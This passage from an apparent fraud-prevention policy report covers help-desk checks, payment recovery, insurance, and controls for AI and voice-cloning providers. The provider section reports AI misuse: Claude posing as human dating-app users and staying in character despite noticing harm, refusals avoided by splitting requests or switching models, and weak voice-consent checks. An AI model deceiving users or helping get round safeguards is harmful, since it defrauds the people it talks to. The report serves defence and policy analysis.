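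### A delay and a notice after each reset

Attackers in these campaigns registered their own device within minutes. A company can counter this by restricting an account for a day after a reset or a new device registration. The employee could still read email and work on existing files, but could not export data in bulk, add another device or approve a payment.

The company should tell the real employee about the change during that day. It should send the notice to contact details it held before the reset, and to the employee's manager, because an intruder can delete a message from the mailbox. The notice should name the new device and give a number to call. The company should also ask whether anyone phoned the employee about the change, since UNC6671's callers gave employees an innocent explanation for any security alert in advance.

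The security team can also look for patterns across accounts. One group in Unit 42's research registered a device called "Pixel 10a" on several victims' accounts. If the same unfamiliar device appears on two employees' accounts, that is a good reason to lock both.

### Approving connected applications

Stronger sign-in does not stop an employee from connecting a malicious app, as UNC6040's victims did, because the employee has logged in legitimately. Mandiant recommends blocking every app that an administrator has not approved. Google also advises companies to limit who can export data in bulk and to set alerts for large downloads. In one UNC6040 case, the victim detected the theft and cut off access after the attackers had taken about 10 per cent of the data.

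Staff will have to wait for new apps, and some will look for ways around the rule. A company can reduce both problems by approving common apps in advance and answering other requests within a working day.

### Separate rules for administrators

An administrator's account can often reset other people's accounts, so a fraudulent reset of one does far more damage. Mandiant suggests physical security keys for such accounts. A company can go further and bar the ordinary help desk from resetting them, leaving that to two senior IT staff who know the person. The stricter rules should also apply to help-desk agents' own accounts, because agents can get into other people's accounts.

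Administrators also need limits on what they can do alone. At Retool, one employee's access was enough to change customers' email addresses and reset their passwords. Retool has since added a human check on important actions.

### What the checks cost

Strict checks lock out real employees. Someone who loses a phone on a work trip may fail the out-of-office rule, with no manager awake and no office nearby. If the company has no procedure for these cases, agents will make exceptions, and fraudulent callers will learn which stories persuade them.

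Large help desks usually sort requests by risk to manage the load. The following scheme applies Mandiant's advice, with some stricter steps for the riskiest accounts.

| Request | Check |
|---|---|
| Forgotten password, employee still has a registered key | Employee signs in with the key; no call needed |
| Lost phone or key, ordinary employee | Video check and manager's confirmation |
| Lost phone or key, payment staff or executive | The same, plus a day of restricted access |
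| Lost key, administrator | In person, with two senior IT staff |

Giving everyone a spare key moves many requests into the first row. A traveller with no spare could get a temporary login that opens only email and expires the same day. A company that hires a contractor to run its help desk should put the checks in the contract. It should also avoid paying by the number of calls closed, because that rewards agents for skipping the checks.

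Published figures on the cost of resets are scarce. Transport for London called in all 27,000 employees to reset their passwords after an attack in 2024. Sawyer (2026), in *Jail for ‘Oliver Twist’ hacker*, puts the total cost of the attack at £39 million. Sawyer doesn't explain how the attackers got in, so stricter help-desk checks might not have prevented the attack.

The episode still allows a rough comparison of the time involved. Suppose one in fifty of those employees needed a reset each month, and stricter checks took an extra hour of each employee's time and an extra ten minutes of the agent's. The checks would add about 630 hours a month. If the mass reset took each employee two hours including travel, it used 54,000 hours, about as much as seven years of the stricter checks.

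## Acting after money has been sent

When staff discover that they have paid a fraudster, the money may still be in a bank account. Only the bank, the police or a court can freeze it there, so the company has to contact them before the fraudster empties the account.

### The first hours

One person should phone the bank while another reports the fraud to the police. The steps below are in order of urgency.

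1. Ring the sending bank's fraud desk on a number already on file. Give the date, amount, receiving account and payment reference, and ask the bank to stop anything that has not yet left.
2. Ask the same person to recall the payments that have left, and write down the name and the time.
3. Report the fraud to the police or the national reporting centre, which in the United States is IC3, with full details of each transfer.
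4. Contact the receiving bank's fraud team directly.
5. Save every message, call log, voicemail and meeting recording.
6. Search for other payments to the same accounts, and for email accounts the fraudster may have entered.

A recall is a request from one bank to another, and the receiving bank can refuse it. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* therefore advises victims to ask for a hold harmless letter or letter of indemnity as well, which protects the receiving bank if it returns the money and the recall was a mistake. Banks differ in how much help they give, so a company should ask its bank in advance what it will do.

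Victims should report to the police without waiting for the receiving bank to answer. In August 2025 the FBI received a complaint from home buyers who had sent more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. The buyers had told their own bank, and the real lawyers had tried the receiving bank without success. The FBI then asked the receiving bank to freeze the account, and the full amount was still there.

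Chat messages can disappear on a timer, and some phone systems delete recordings after a set period, so IT staff should export both the same day. A voicemail is especially useful for determining whether a machine produced the voice. Nobody should confront the fraudster, who might then move the money sooner.

The search for other payments matters because many victims pay more than once. Scoular made three transfers, Fideuram made 11 and Arup made 15. Until the search is complete, the company should hold all payments to recently added accounts. It should also warn the real lawyer or supplier whose name the fraudster used, and notify its insurer.

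### Why recovery gets harder with time

The first account usually belongs to a money mule or a shell company. The fraudsters then move the money to a second account, often in another country, and divide it among others. At the start, one bank can freeze all the money. If the fraudsters split it three ways at each step, for example, then after two steps nine banks may have to act, each under a different country's law.

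The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which asks banks to freeze stolen payments, can pursue money into a second account (a "second hop") if it learns of that transfer when it starts work. There may be little time to act. In a March 2025 case, a buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fake title company. The owner of the receiving account, also a fraud victim, had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The team had to request freezes in both the United States and Hong Kong.

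Money is even harder to recover once it has been converted to cryptocurrency, because no bank can recall the payment. Transfers on most blockchains are public, so investigators can often follow them, but criminals can obscure the trail by swapping one token for another on a different blockchain. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) describes a scheme in Thailand that used such swaps to move money from romance scams. Police found that a 20-year-old suspect's wallet had processed more than $122.5 million in ten months. An exchange can still freeze an account it controls if police contact it in time.

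The speed of the decline varies from case to case. A commodity firm in Singapore received an email from a fake supplier on 15 July 2024, sent $42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste, and went to the police on 23 July. The authorities still recovered over $40 million, according to INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*. A company that discovers a fraud a week late should therefore still report it.

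### How much the authorities freeze

The FBI's annual report gives the Recovery Asset Team's totals for 2025. The attempted amount for transfers abroad is the total minus the domestic figure.

| Destination | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
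| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

Transfers abroad averaged about $1 million, against $233,000 for domestic ones, so the foreign cases are more like large corporate frauds. BEC victims have one advantage in that most pay by bank transfer. Wire and similar transfers made up 86 per cent of the transaction types they reported.

These rates are probably better than an average victim can expect. The team forwards a case to the receiving bank only if it meets certain criteria, and people who report late or have lost track of the money are less likely to qualify. The 3,900 incidents equal less than a sixth of the number of BEC complaints in 2025, and many of them were other kinds of fraud. The FBI also counts money as a success once a bank has frozen it, but the victim may have to wait much longer to get it back, especially if several victims paid into the same account.

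An early report can also protect other victims. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account the Missouri buyer had sent money to. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the Oregon bank to confirm the instructions. They proved to be fraudulent, and the Oregon bank recalled the wire.

Police can use INTERPOL's Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP), launched in 2022, to ask police in another country to block an international transfer. During an operation from January to April 2026, police in Singapore and Oman used it to block $6.6 million that a commodity trader had lost to a false supplier. In an earlier case, a Korean steel company noticed forged shipping documents after paying $3.91 million into an account in Dubai, and recovered all the money, according to INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation*.

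INTERPOL publishes no success rate for I-GRIP comparable to the FBI's 58 per cent. The 2026 operation intercepted $293 million and blocked 31,014 bank accounts across 97 countries and territories, but those figures include the results of raids and other police work, and INTERPOL does not say how much the criminals had tried to steal. INTERPOL also says it has supported more than 1,500 cross-border fraud cases since 2024, involving $1.1 billion, but that is the amount lost, not the amount recovered. The individual cases it publicises are successes, so they show that money can be recovered but not how often this happens.

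### What Fideuram recovered

Fideuram recovered its money in two ways. A Chinese bank blocked more than €40 million and returned it through interbank channels, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Il Post reports that the bank acted immediately. Milan prosecutors obtained a seizure order for another €13 million in a Portuguese bank by working with Lisbon magistrates through Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) dates the seizure to May, three months after the fraud.

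The Chinese bank returned about 42 per cent of the €95 million without waiting for a court, and the Portuguese money brings the total to about 56 per cent, close to the FBI's rate for transfers abroad. Fideuram had an advantage because, as a bank, it could directly use systems that other companies must ask their bank to use.

The timing probably helped too. Il Giornale credits Fideuram's internal controls with raising the alarm, while Williams credits the Portuguese bank's warning. By Williams's figures, about €42 million left on the day of that warning, so much of the money may have been sent only hours before Fideuram began calling other banks.

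Prosecutors are pursuing the missing cryptocurrency, worth at least €36 million, through letters rogatory (formal requests from one country's judicial authorities to another's). They hope to reach it before the thieves turn it into cash. They have registered a suspect, who may have used a fictitious name. At this late stage, police can also use INTERPOL's Silver Notices, introduced in January 2025 to trace criminal assets across borders. More than 200 requests are active, covering assets worth $2.2 billion.

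### Who bears the rest of the loss

A company that authorised the payment usually bears any loss it cannot recover, even if the employee who sent it was deceived. Fideuram appears to have taken no action against its former chairman. Some countries make banks refund certain victims, but these rules mostly protect individuals and very small organisations.

Britain has one of the broadest refund schemes. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which someone deceives a customer into making a transfer. Sole traders can be eligible. The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund, which is limited to £85,000 per claim, and up to £100 may be deducted.

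The scheme leaves out most of the victims described in this report:

- Among businesses it covers only microenterprises, which in British law have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Charities must have an income below £1 million.
- It excludes payments abroad, which rules out transfers like those in the Fideuram case.
- It excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and most payments between two accounts belonging to the same person.
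- Firms can refuse a customer who did not take enough care, though they did so in only 3 per cent of claims.

Under the cap, even a covered victim would recover only a few per cent of the smallest loss that prosecutors itemised in the New York case. The regulator first planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after banks raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

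Published refund rates depend on which losses they count. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88 per cent of the money in reimbursable claims (£316 million) between October 2024 and March 2026. The total includes sums above the cap, which firms did not have to refund. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that victims recovered 65 per cent of all APP losses, including those outside the rules, up from 54 per cent before the scheme.

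Making banks reimburse victims seems to have reduced fraud. Frontier Economics found that the value of APP scams sent over Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. The largest falls came at firms that had previously had the most fraud. Because the receiving firm now pays half of each reimbursement, it has a reason to find and close the accounts that fraudsters use. The rules changed for every firm at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group and could attribute the fall only partly to the scheme. They also found signs that some fraud had moved to areas the scheme does not cover.

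A similar duty to refund larger companies would give banks more reason to question big transfers to new accounts. But companies can afford controls that individuals cannot, and a guaranteed refund might make them less careful. Frontier Economics found no sign that consumers had become careless, but a finance department with a refund of millions at stake may behave differently. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, but its list of topics does not include cover for larger firms.

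Other rules protect companies even less. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that banks should refund consumers deceived by someone posing as their own bank, but this would not help a company deceived by a false chief executive. In the United States, the commercial law on wire transfers generally makes customers bear the loss from payments they authorised. The receiving bank may also rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. In 2025 a federal appeals court overturned a judgment of about $559,000 that Studco, a maker of metal building parts, had won after paying a fraudster posing as a supplier, because the credit union that held the fraudster's account had not actually known about the mismatched name.

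### Whether insurance covers a cloned voice

A company may have both cyber insurance, which covers attacks on its computer systems, and crime insurance, which covers theft and some kinds of fraud. Even together, they may not cover a payment made after a convincing fake call. *Deepfake deception* (2026), a guide by the law firm Kennedys, explains that cyber policies often require a failure of the company's network security. An insurer can argue that no such failure occurred because the caller deceived a person and never entered a system. A policy that covers phishing may not cover the loss either, if it defines phishing as requiring a compromised email account.

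The next step is a claim on the crime insurance policy. American courts have disagreed about whether these policies cover frauds that mix emails and calls. None of the three cases below involved a cloned voice.

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apache, 2016 | Caller posing as a supplier asked for new bank details; a forged letter followed by email | Court found no computer fraud cover for a loss of about $2.4 million |
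| Medidata, 2018 | Emails in the president's name and a call from a false lawyer | Court upheld cover for about $4.8 million |
| Mississippi Silicon, 2021 | Emails from a false supplier | Court limited cover to the $100,000 the insurer had paid, on a loss of about $1 million |

The court in the Apache case held that the email was incidental to the fraud, and warned that a broader reading would turn computer fraud cover into cover for fraud in general. Medidata won because the fraudsters had manipulated how their messages appeared in its email system. A company that lost money in a scheme like the New York group's could argue that the fraudsters used a computer to produce the voice. Its insurer would probably reply that the company's own computers worked normally and that an employee chose to pay. The Apache reasoning supports the insurer's position, particularly if the first message came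 through a genuine electronic signature service.

Mississippi Silicon's policy did cover payments made by deceived employees, but under a separate section with a much lower limit. Many companies' policies have a similar section, often called social engineering cover. A limit of $100,000 would have covered less than 4 per cent of the smallest itemised New York loss. Before renewing, a company should ask its insurer in writing which section applies if an employee pays after hearing a cloned voice, and what the limit is.

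The company should also ask which checks staff must complete, since some policies pay only if an employee called the requester back on a number already on file. Apache's employee did call, but used the number on the fraudsters' letter. Kennedys expects underwriters to look more closely at approval rules and identity checks, and advises companies to document their controls. A log of which number each approver called, and when, would help show whether the company met a callback condition.

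## Deciding what language-model providers should detect and block

A company that has lost money to an impersonator can usually trace the fraud back only to the first message. If the attackers used a commercial language model to choose the target or write the cover story, the AI provider may have a record of this from days or weeks earlier. The provider could have closed the account or warned the company before the call, but only if it could distinguish the attackers' requests from those of other users.

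### What a provider can see

In one afternoon, a customer might ask a model to summarize a manufacturer's annual report, list its finance staff, write a polite email about a confidential acquisition, and translate a confidentiality agreement. Investors, recruiters and lawyers ask for these things every day, so a provider that judges each request alone has no good reason to refuse any of them. Together, the requests look like preparation for the New York scheme, especially if the customer then makes the same requests about a second manufacturer and signs the email with a different chief executive's name.

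A language-model provider doesn't see the call, which runs through a voice-cloning tool and a phone company, or the payment, which runs through a bank. It sees the victim's replies only if the fraudster pastes them in for translation or advice. Some customers reach the model through another company's app, so the provider may not know who is typing. Others use a zero data retention service, where the provider does not store the text of their requests. If the fraudster runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer sees none of the requests.

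### What providers have published

UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, used Google's language model Gemini to profile valuable targets, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It looked up large defence and cybersecurity companies and mapped their technical jobs and salaries. A real recruiter would do the same, and Google acknowledges that the activity blurs the line between professional research and reconnaissance. An Iranian group, APT42, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario likely to get a reply.

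In another case, Google Threat Intelligence Group could connect the requests to an attack. An unidentified group used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. Google also investigates break-ins for other companies, so unlike most AI providers, it can sometimes see both the requests and the attack that follows.

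The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes the activity closest to payment fraud. Attackers asked models for detailed hierarchies of departments at large companies, including finance and human resources, and for the companies' relationships with outside firms. An exposure audit looks for the same information. Google doesn't name the attackers or report any resulting fraud. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers who had moved beyond simple prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work together.

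The scam case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was much larger. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude, Anthropic's model, to pose as users while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which made the apps look genuine. Another company's small model suggested replies for these workers, and a third model made pictures.

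Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. Its members also posed as police and demanded fines for invented crimes. They translated messages to victims, created images of forged passports and legal notices, and tracked their workers' debts and disciplinary fines. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' conversations that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could not verify the losses. An earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of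 our models* (2026), describes a fake dating agency that targeted young Indonesian men with a combination of an automated chatbot and prompts typed by hand.

None of these cases ended with a cloned executive asking an accounts department for money. That may mean gangs that commit this fraud rarely use commercial language models, or that providers rarely recognise them when they do. Providers also choose what to publish, and Anthropic says the cases it reports are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but they don't reliably show how often.

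### Refusing a single request

Refusals work best against people who openly state a malicious purpose. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian attacker, but its safeguards were less consistent when he asked for smaller pieces of the work. In the 2024 phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues, the models never refused to research the volunteers.

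Refusing more often would also block legitimate requests, because executive assistants routinely write emails in their bosses' names. A provider can reasonably refuse narrower requests, such as one for a message in a real executive's name that asks for money and tells the recipient not to speak to colleagues. Even then, the person asking may be preparing a fraud training exercise.

A refusal also doesn't stop an attacker from taking the request to another model. In one biology case that Anthropic describes, the operator of a research platform built a system that used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The provider should therefore treat a refusal as a reason to review the rest of the account.

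### Monitoring the whole account

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest published account-level analysis of misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The results therefore concern hacking, and a fraudster who only wrote letters would probably not appear in them.

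Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. Security teams often multiply such factors, which gives zero if any one of them is zero. Adding them makes sense for fraud too, because a customer who has profiled forty payment clerks and drafted letters in their bosses' names is worth investigating even if nobody has found a victim yet.

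The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). Targeted phishing was about as common among the lowest-risk accounts as among the highest-risk ones. A provider that only counts suspicious requests will therefore rank accounts badly. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise.

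Monitoring has the same false-alarm problem as voice detectors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has 100 million accounts, fraudsters run 10,000 of them, and its software flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and 0.1 per cent of the honest ones. The software would flag 9,000 fraudulent accounts and about 100,000 honest ones, so only about one flagged account in twelve would be fraudulent.

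A second, independent signal makes it much easier to separate fraudsters from honest customers. If half of the flagged fraudsters also share a payment card or network address with a banned account, but only one in a thousand of the flagged honest customers does, the provider is left with 4,500 fraudsters and about 100 honest people. It can then have staff review each account before closing it. Such signals can also come from other companies, as when OpenAI began its Cambodian investigation after a lead from WhatsApp.

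### Limiting bulk profiles of private people

A provider could limit how many private individuals a customer may profile in a day. Casoria and Romano's software produced a profile for less than 20 cents, so price alone won't deter fraudsters. A limit would particularly protect payment clerks because, unlike chief executives, they are not public figures.

A daily limit on how many people a user can profile would catch the Iranian-linked user whom Anthropic found automatically profiling hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. It probably wouldn't catch a selective fraudster. If the New York group approached 3,000 companies over the roughly 600 days that prosecutors describe, and profiled one person at each, it needed only about five profiles a day. A limit low enough to stop that would also make recruiters' work impossible.

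The customer's next step is a better sign of fraud. A recruiter who has looked up the payments managers of twenty companies usually writes to them in her own name, while a fraudster writes to them posing as their chief executives. A limit on the number of profiles is also useless once a customer has software that collects them without the model. Another Iranian group got help with surveillance software of this kind, although Claude refused its explicit profiling requests.

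### Checking who the customer is

An identity check gives investigators a name and makes it harder for a banned customer to come back. In one biology case, Anthropic banned an operator's accounts in May 2026, and he regained access within days.

Organised groups can often get round a check made only at sign-up. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes tools that automatically open accounts and pass phone verification, and services that pool many accounts so that no single one stands out. Other attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model. A hacktivist campaign in 2026 ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, so identity checks would have led to the keys' rightful owners.

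Checks make more sense when someone asks for unusual access. A provider could let anybody draft emails but require proof of a real business before letting a customer compile hundreds of profiles of people a day. Guru and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for hacking, in which Anthropic lets verified defenders continue work that its safeguards would otherwise restrict. The provider should check again when a customer's behaviour suddenly changes, which is one of the few signs of a stolen API key.

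### Sharing what one company finds

Fraudsters use several companies' services, so each company sees only part of the scheme. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that attackers increasingly appeared to use more than one AI model. In the dating-app case, Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies involved and Apple and Google, whose app stores had carried the apps. OpenAI shared its findings in the Cambodian case with "industry partners and relevant authorities", but didn't say whether these included banks.

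Banks could use some of this information immediately. A fraudster who asks a model to polish a payment instruction may paste in the receiving account number. If the provider reports it, the bank can question payments into that account before any money arrives. An earlier freeze protected the Oregon city this way, and a provider's report might protect others.

The provider can also warn the target. Anthropic contacted victims of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group whose affiliates had misused Claude. A company that learns someone has been drafting letters in its chief executive's name can alert its payment staff the same day. A warning may be the most valuable thing a provider can offer, because it still helps if the attacker moves to another model.

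### What the controls cost other people

| Measure | Recruiters | Journalists | Security testers | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing single requests | Very little | Some refusals when studying scam messages | Need an exemption to write test emails | Little effect if the provider does not store the request |
| Account monitoring | Risk of suspension in the middle of a hiring drive | Research into a firm's staff can look like a fraudster's | Authorised tests look like attacks | Provider stores conversations, and staff read some |
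| Profile limits | Highest cost, since bulk searches are their job | Slower work on large leaks | Slower exposure audits | Protects the people being profiled |
| Identity checks | A short delay | Loss of anonymity, which is dangerous under some governments | A short delay, with a client contract as proof | Provider holds identity documents that thieves want |
| Sharing findings | Little, unless wrongly listed | May expose unpublished work | Test websites may end up on block lists | Depends on whether companies share account numbers or conversations |

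The loss of privacy is the hardest drawback of monitoring to reduce. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a provider can't examine a pattern across weeks without keeping some record of its users' conversations. It could store a few labels, such as "wrote as a named executive", and keep the full text only for accounts that its software has flagged. This would protect most customers' privacy, but investigators would have less evidence when the software missed a fraud.

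Mistakes also do more harm once companies share their findings. A wrongly accused customer who loses access to one chatbot can use another, but one whose name is shared with every provider and bank may struggle to open an account anywhere. Companies can limit the harm by sharing the fraudsters' websites, phone numbers and receiving accounts, but not customers' conversations, and by giving people a way to appeal. Some of the people typing in OpenAI's case may themselves have been trafficking victims, which is another reason for care.

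### Whether attackers would simply move

The main argument for legal duties is that providers have weak reasons to look for fraud. Investigations cost money and sometimes lose a paying customer, while the losses from fraud fall on people who aren't customers. British banks were in a similar position until refund rules made them bear some of the losses from scams, and scams seem to have fallen partly as a result.

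The comparison with banks is limited because a bank knows that a payment happened, while a provider rarely finds out whether a draft led to a loss. If providers had to refund victims, they would probably refuse to write anything that resembled a business letter. A more workable law would require them to investigate credible leads, keep records on high-volume customers, answer banks promptly and publish comparable figures.

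Attackers' behaviour is some evidence that controls help. They steal API keys, buy access from resellers and open accounts in bulk, which they would have little reason to do if a free model served them equally well. Criminals sold a tool called Xanthorox as an independent model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on commercial models and open-source components. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, safeguards limited a researcher to the company's weakest models, which gave him much less help.

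Writing a fraudulent email is far easier than planning a virology experiment, though. A small open-weight model can produce a polite note about an acquisition, and Scoular's attackers wrote theirs without any model. The New York group could probably have afforded to research each company by hand, and some scam gangs have found forced labour cheaper than software. Bans also can't stop a system that no longer depends on the provider's models. When Anthropic banned the developer of a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, the platform kept running on local models.

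The effect of a ban therefore probably depends on the kind of fraud. The dating-app studio sent about 170,000 messages a day, which would take about 340 people to type by hand if each could write 500. A ban would ruin the business if the studio had to go back to typing, but if it could switch to an open-weight model, its conversations might only get a little worse. Controls matter more when an AI agent has to research thousands of companies on its own, because weaker models are more likely to make mistakes over a long task.

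Several kinds of evidence would show which side is closer to the truth:

- **What banned groups do next.** AI companies and messaging services could follow the same fake personas for six months after a ban. If the personas return within a week and write equally well, the ban achieved little.
- **What police find on seized computers.** If the tools are mostly open-weight models, controls on commercial ones come too late.
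- **The price of stolen access.** If the price on criminal markets rises when providers tighten their checks, and buyers still pay it, open-weight models are not a good substitute.
- **A trial with consenting companies.** Researchers could give testers a leading commercial model, an open-weight model or no model, and compare how many firms each group can approach in a week and how often staff complete an independent check.

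The trial would show how much less effective fraudsters become when they switch from commercial to open-weight models, which is the most that controls can achieve by forcing them to switch. If testers with an open-weight model did as well as those with the best commercial model, strict refusals would mostly inconvenience honest users. Account monitoring would still be worth some of its cost, because many fraudsters keep using commercial models out of habit, and each one a provider detects gives it a chance to warn a target.

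## Deciding what voice-cloning and calling services should require

A cloned voice passes through several companies before it reaches an employee. Suppose a fraudster wants to phone a payments manager using the finance director's voice, taken from a conference video. The fraudster sends the recording to a cloning service. If software holds the conversation, as in the ViKing experiment, an automated calling platform dials the number and plays the voice. A telephone carrier or messaging app then delivers the call.

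| Company | What it sees | What it can do | When the fraud avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning service | The recording, the customer's account, often the words | Demand proof of consent, refuse certain voices, mark the audio | The fraudster runs an open-weight model |
| Automated calling platform | The script, the numbers dialled, the customer's account | Check who the customer is and whether the calling number is theirs | A person makes the call |
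| Telephone carrier | The two numbers, but not the conversation | Sign calls, or block them | The call goes through an app |
| Messaging app | The sender's account and whom it contacts | Warn about strangers, close accounts | The fraud uses email and ordinary calls |

The calling platform is the only one of the four that may have the voice, the words and the phone number together. It could refuse to let a new customer phone a company's accounts department while posing as that company's chief executive. But a fraudster who talks through voice conversion software can use an ordinary phone and doesn't need a calling platform.

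### Proof that the speaker agrees

Some cloning services only ask customers to tick a box saying they have permission. Others use a consent check, in which the speaker records a statement and software compares that voice with the one in the sample.

Microsoft requires a consent check for its personal voice feature, which lets a business make a synthetic copy of someone's voice. The speaker has to state their name and the name of the company that will use the recordings. A fraudster with only a conference video does not have this statement. But the wording is public, so a fraudster has time to prepare a forgery. A script that changed with each request would leave much less time. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* also limits customers to uses that the company has approved in advance.

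The check takes place before the voice is cloned, so a poor phone line doesn't weaken it. It doesn't stop an accomplice who plays an unfamiliar lawyer in his own voice, or a fraudster who tricks the speaker into reading the statement.

### Consumer Reports' test of six products

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a comparison of these safeguards in March 2025. It chose six companies that offered voice cloning free or cheaply and that varied in how they guarded against misuse. With each company's service, testers tried to clone the voice of a Consumer Reports employee from publicly available audio. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by the organization's head of technology policy, describes the method. The prices below come from NBC Miami.

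| Product | Proof of consent | Details needed for an account | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box | More than a name and email | $5 |
| Speechify | Ticked box | Name, email or both | Free |
| PlayHT | Ticked box | Name, email or both | Free |
| Lovo | Ticked box | Name, email or both | Free |
| Resemble AI | Speaker records live | More than a name and email | $1 |
| Descript | Speaker reads a set statement | Name, email or both | Free |

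The testers easily cloned a voice with the four products that relied on users ticking a box. NBC counted five products with weak safeguards because the testers also easily got around Resemble's check. They had real trouble only with Descript's check.

The test shows how easily an ordinary customer could make a clone without permission. It did not measure whether the clones would fool a colleague or whether the companies would have noticed a fraud later. It also covered only six companies, a small part of the market.

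Two of the six services have changed substantially since. Meta bought PlayHT in July 2025, and the service closed that December, according to ElevenLabs' *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*. Speechify now requires software developers to prove that the speaker agreed, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. On 23 September 2026, it switched off the old method, in which the customer supplied only a name and email address.

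ElevenLabs' position is less clear. Its *Safety* page says the company requires "technological verification" for its Professional tool but mentions no such check for the cheaper Instant tool. The training site FreeAcademy says ElevenLabs has verified every clone since 2026, but the company's own page is the better guide, so the Instant tool may still rely on the customer's word.

Microsoft's written policy is the strictest of the three because it requires both the speaker's statement and an approved purpose. Speechify requires proof of consent from developers, and ElevenLabs relies more on monitoring its customers and banning those who break its rules. ElevenLabs accepts that its safeguards sometimes miss bad actors and block legitimate users.

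### Blocked voices and payment records

A cloning service can compare each uploaded voice with a list of voices it refuses to copy. ElevenLabs blocks celebrities and other voices it considers high-risk, and Consumer Reports wants every service to do the same. Such a list is unlikely to include less well-known people, such as the finance director of a medium-sized manufacturer.

Adding every finance director to the list would create too many false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. A list of 100 voices would then block one innocent upload in 1,000, but a list of 10,000 would block nearly one in ten. The service would also have to store thousands of executives' voice samples, which criminals would want to steal.

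Payment records can help investigators identify who cloned a voice, though they don't prevent the cloning. In 2023 ElevenLabs blamed free anonymous accounts for a wave of abuse and moved cloning to its paid plans, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*. In November 2026 the cheapest plan that included cloning cost $6 a month, according to the software company Fora Soft. But a fraudster can pay with a stolen card, and the record helps only after investigators identify the service and account that produced the voice.

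### Watermarks and tracing

An inaudible watermark depends on two neural networks that developers train together. One adds a faint signal to the speech, and the other learns to detect what remains of that signal after the developers distort the audio as filters and compression would.

Watermarks are hard to preserve in phone calls. A codec compresses the speech for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end, and ordinary phone lines also cut off the higher frequencies. Newer neural codecs, the kind that VALL-E uses to turn speech into codes, do more damage because they can discard weak watermark traces that don't fit their way of representing speech, as *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains.

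Researchers are making progress on watermarks for generated speech. In *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026), the watermark in unedited output from one speech generator gave a signal that would occur by chance about five times in 100 trillion, though the paper warns that even harmless edits can damage a watermark. *CRAW* (2026) made a watermark survive neural codecs by including them in training, which somewhat reduced sound quality. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that training against two efficient codecs together also gave promising results on codecs not used in training, with little loss of quality.

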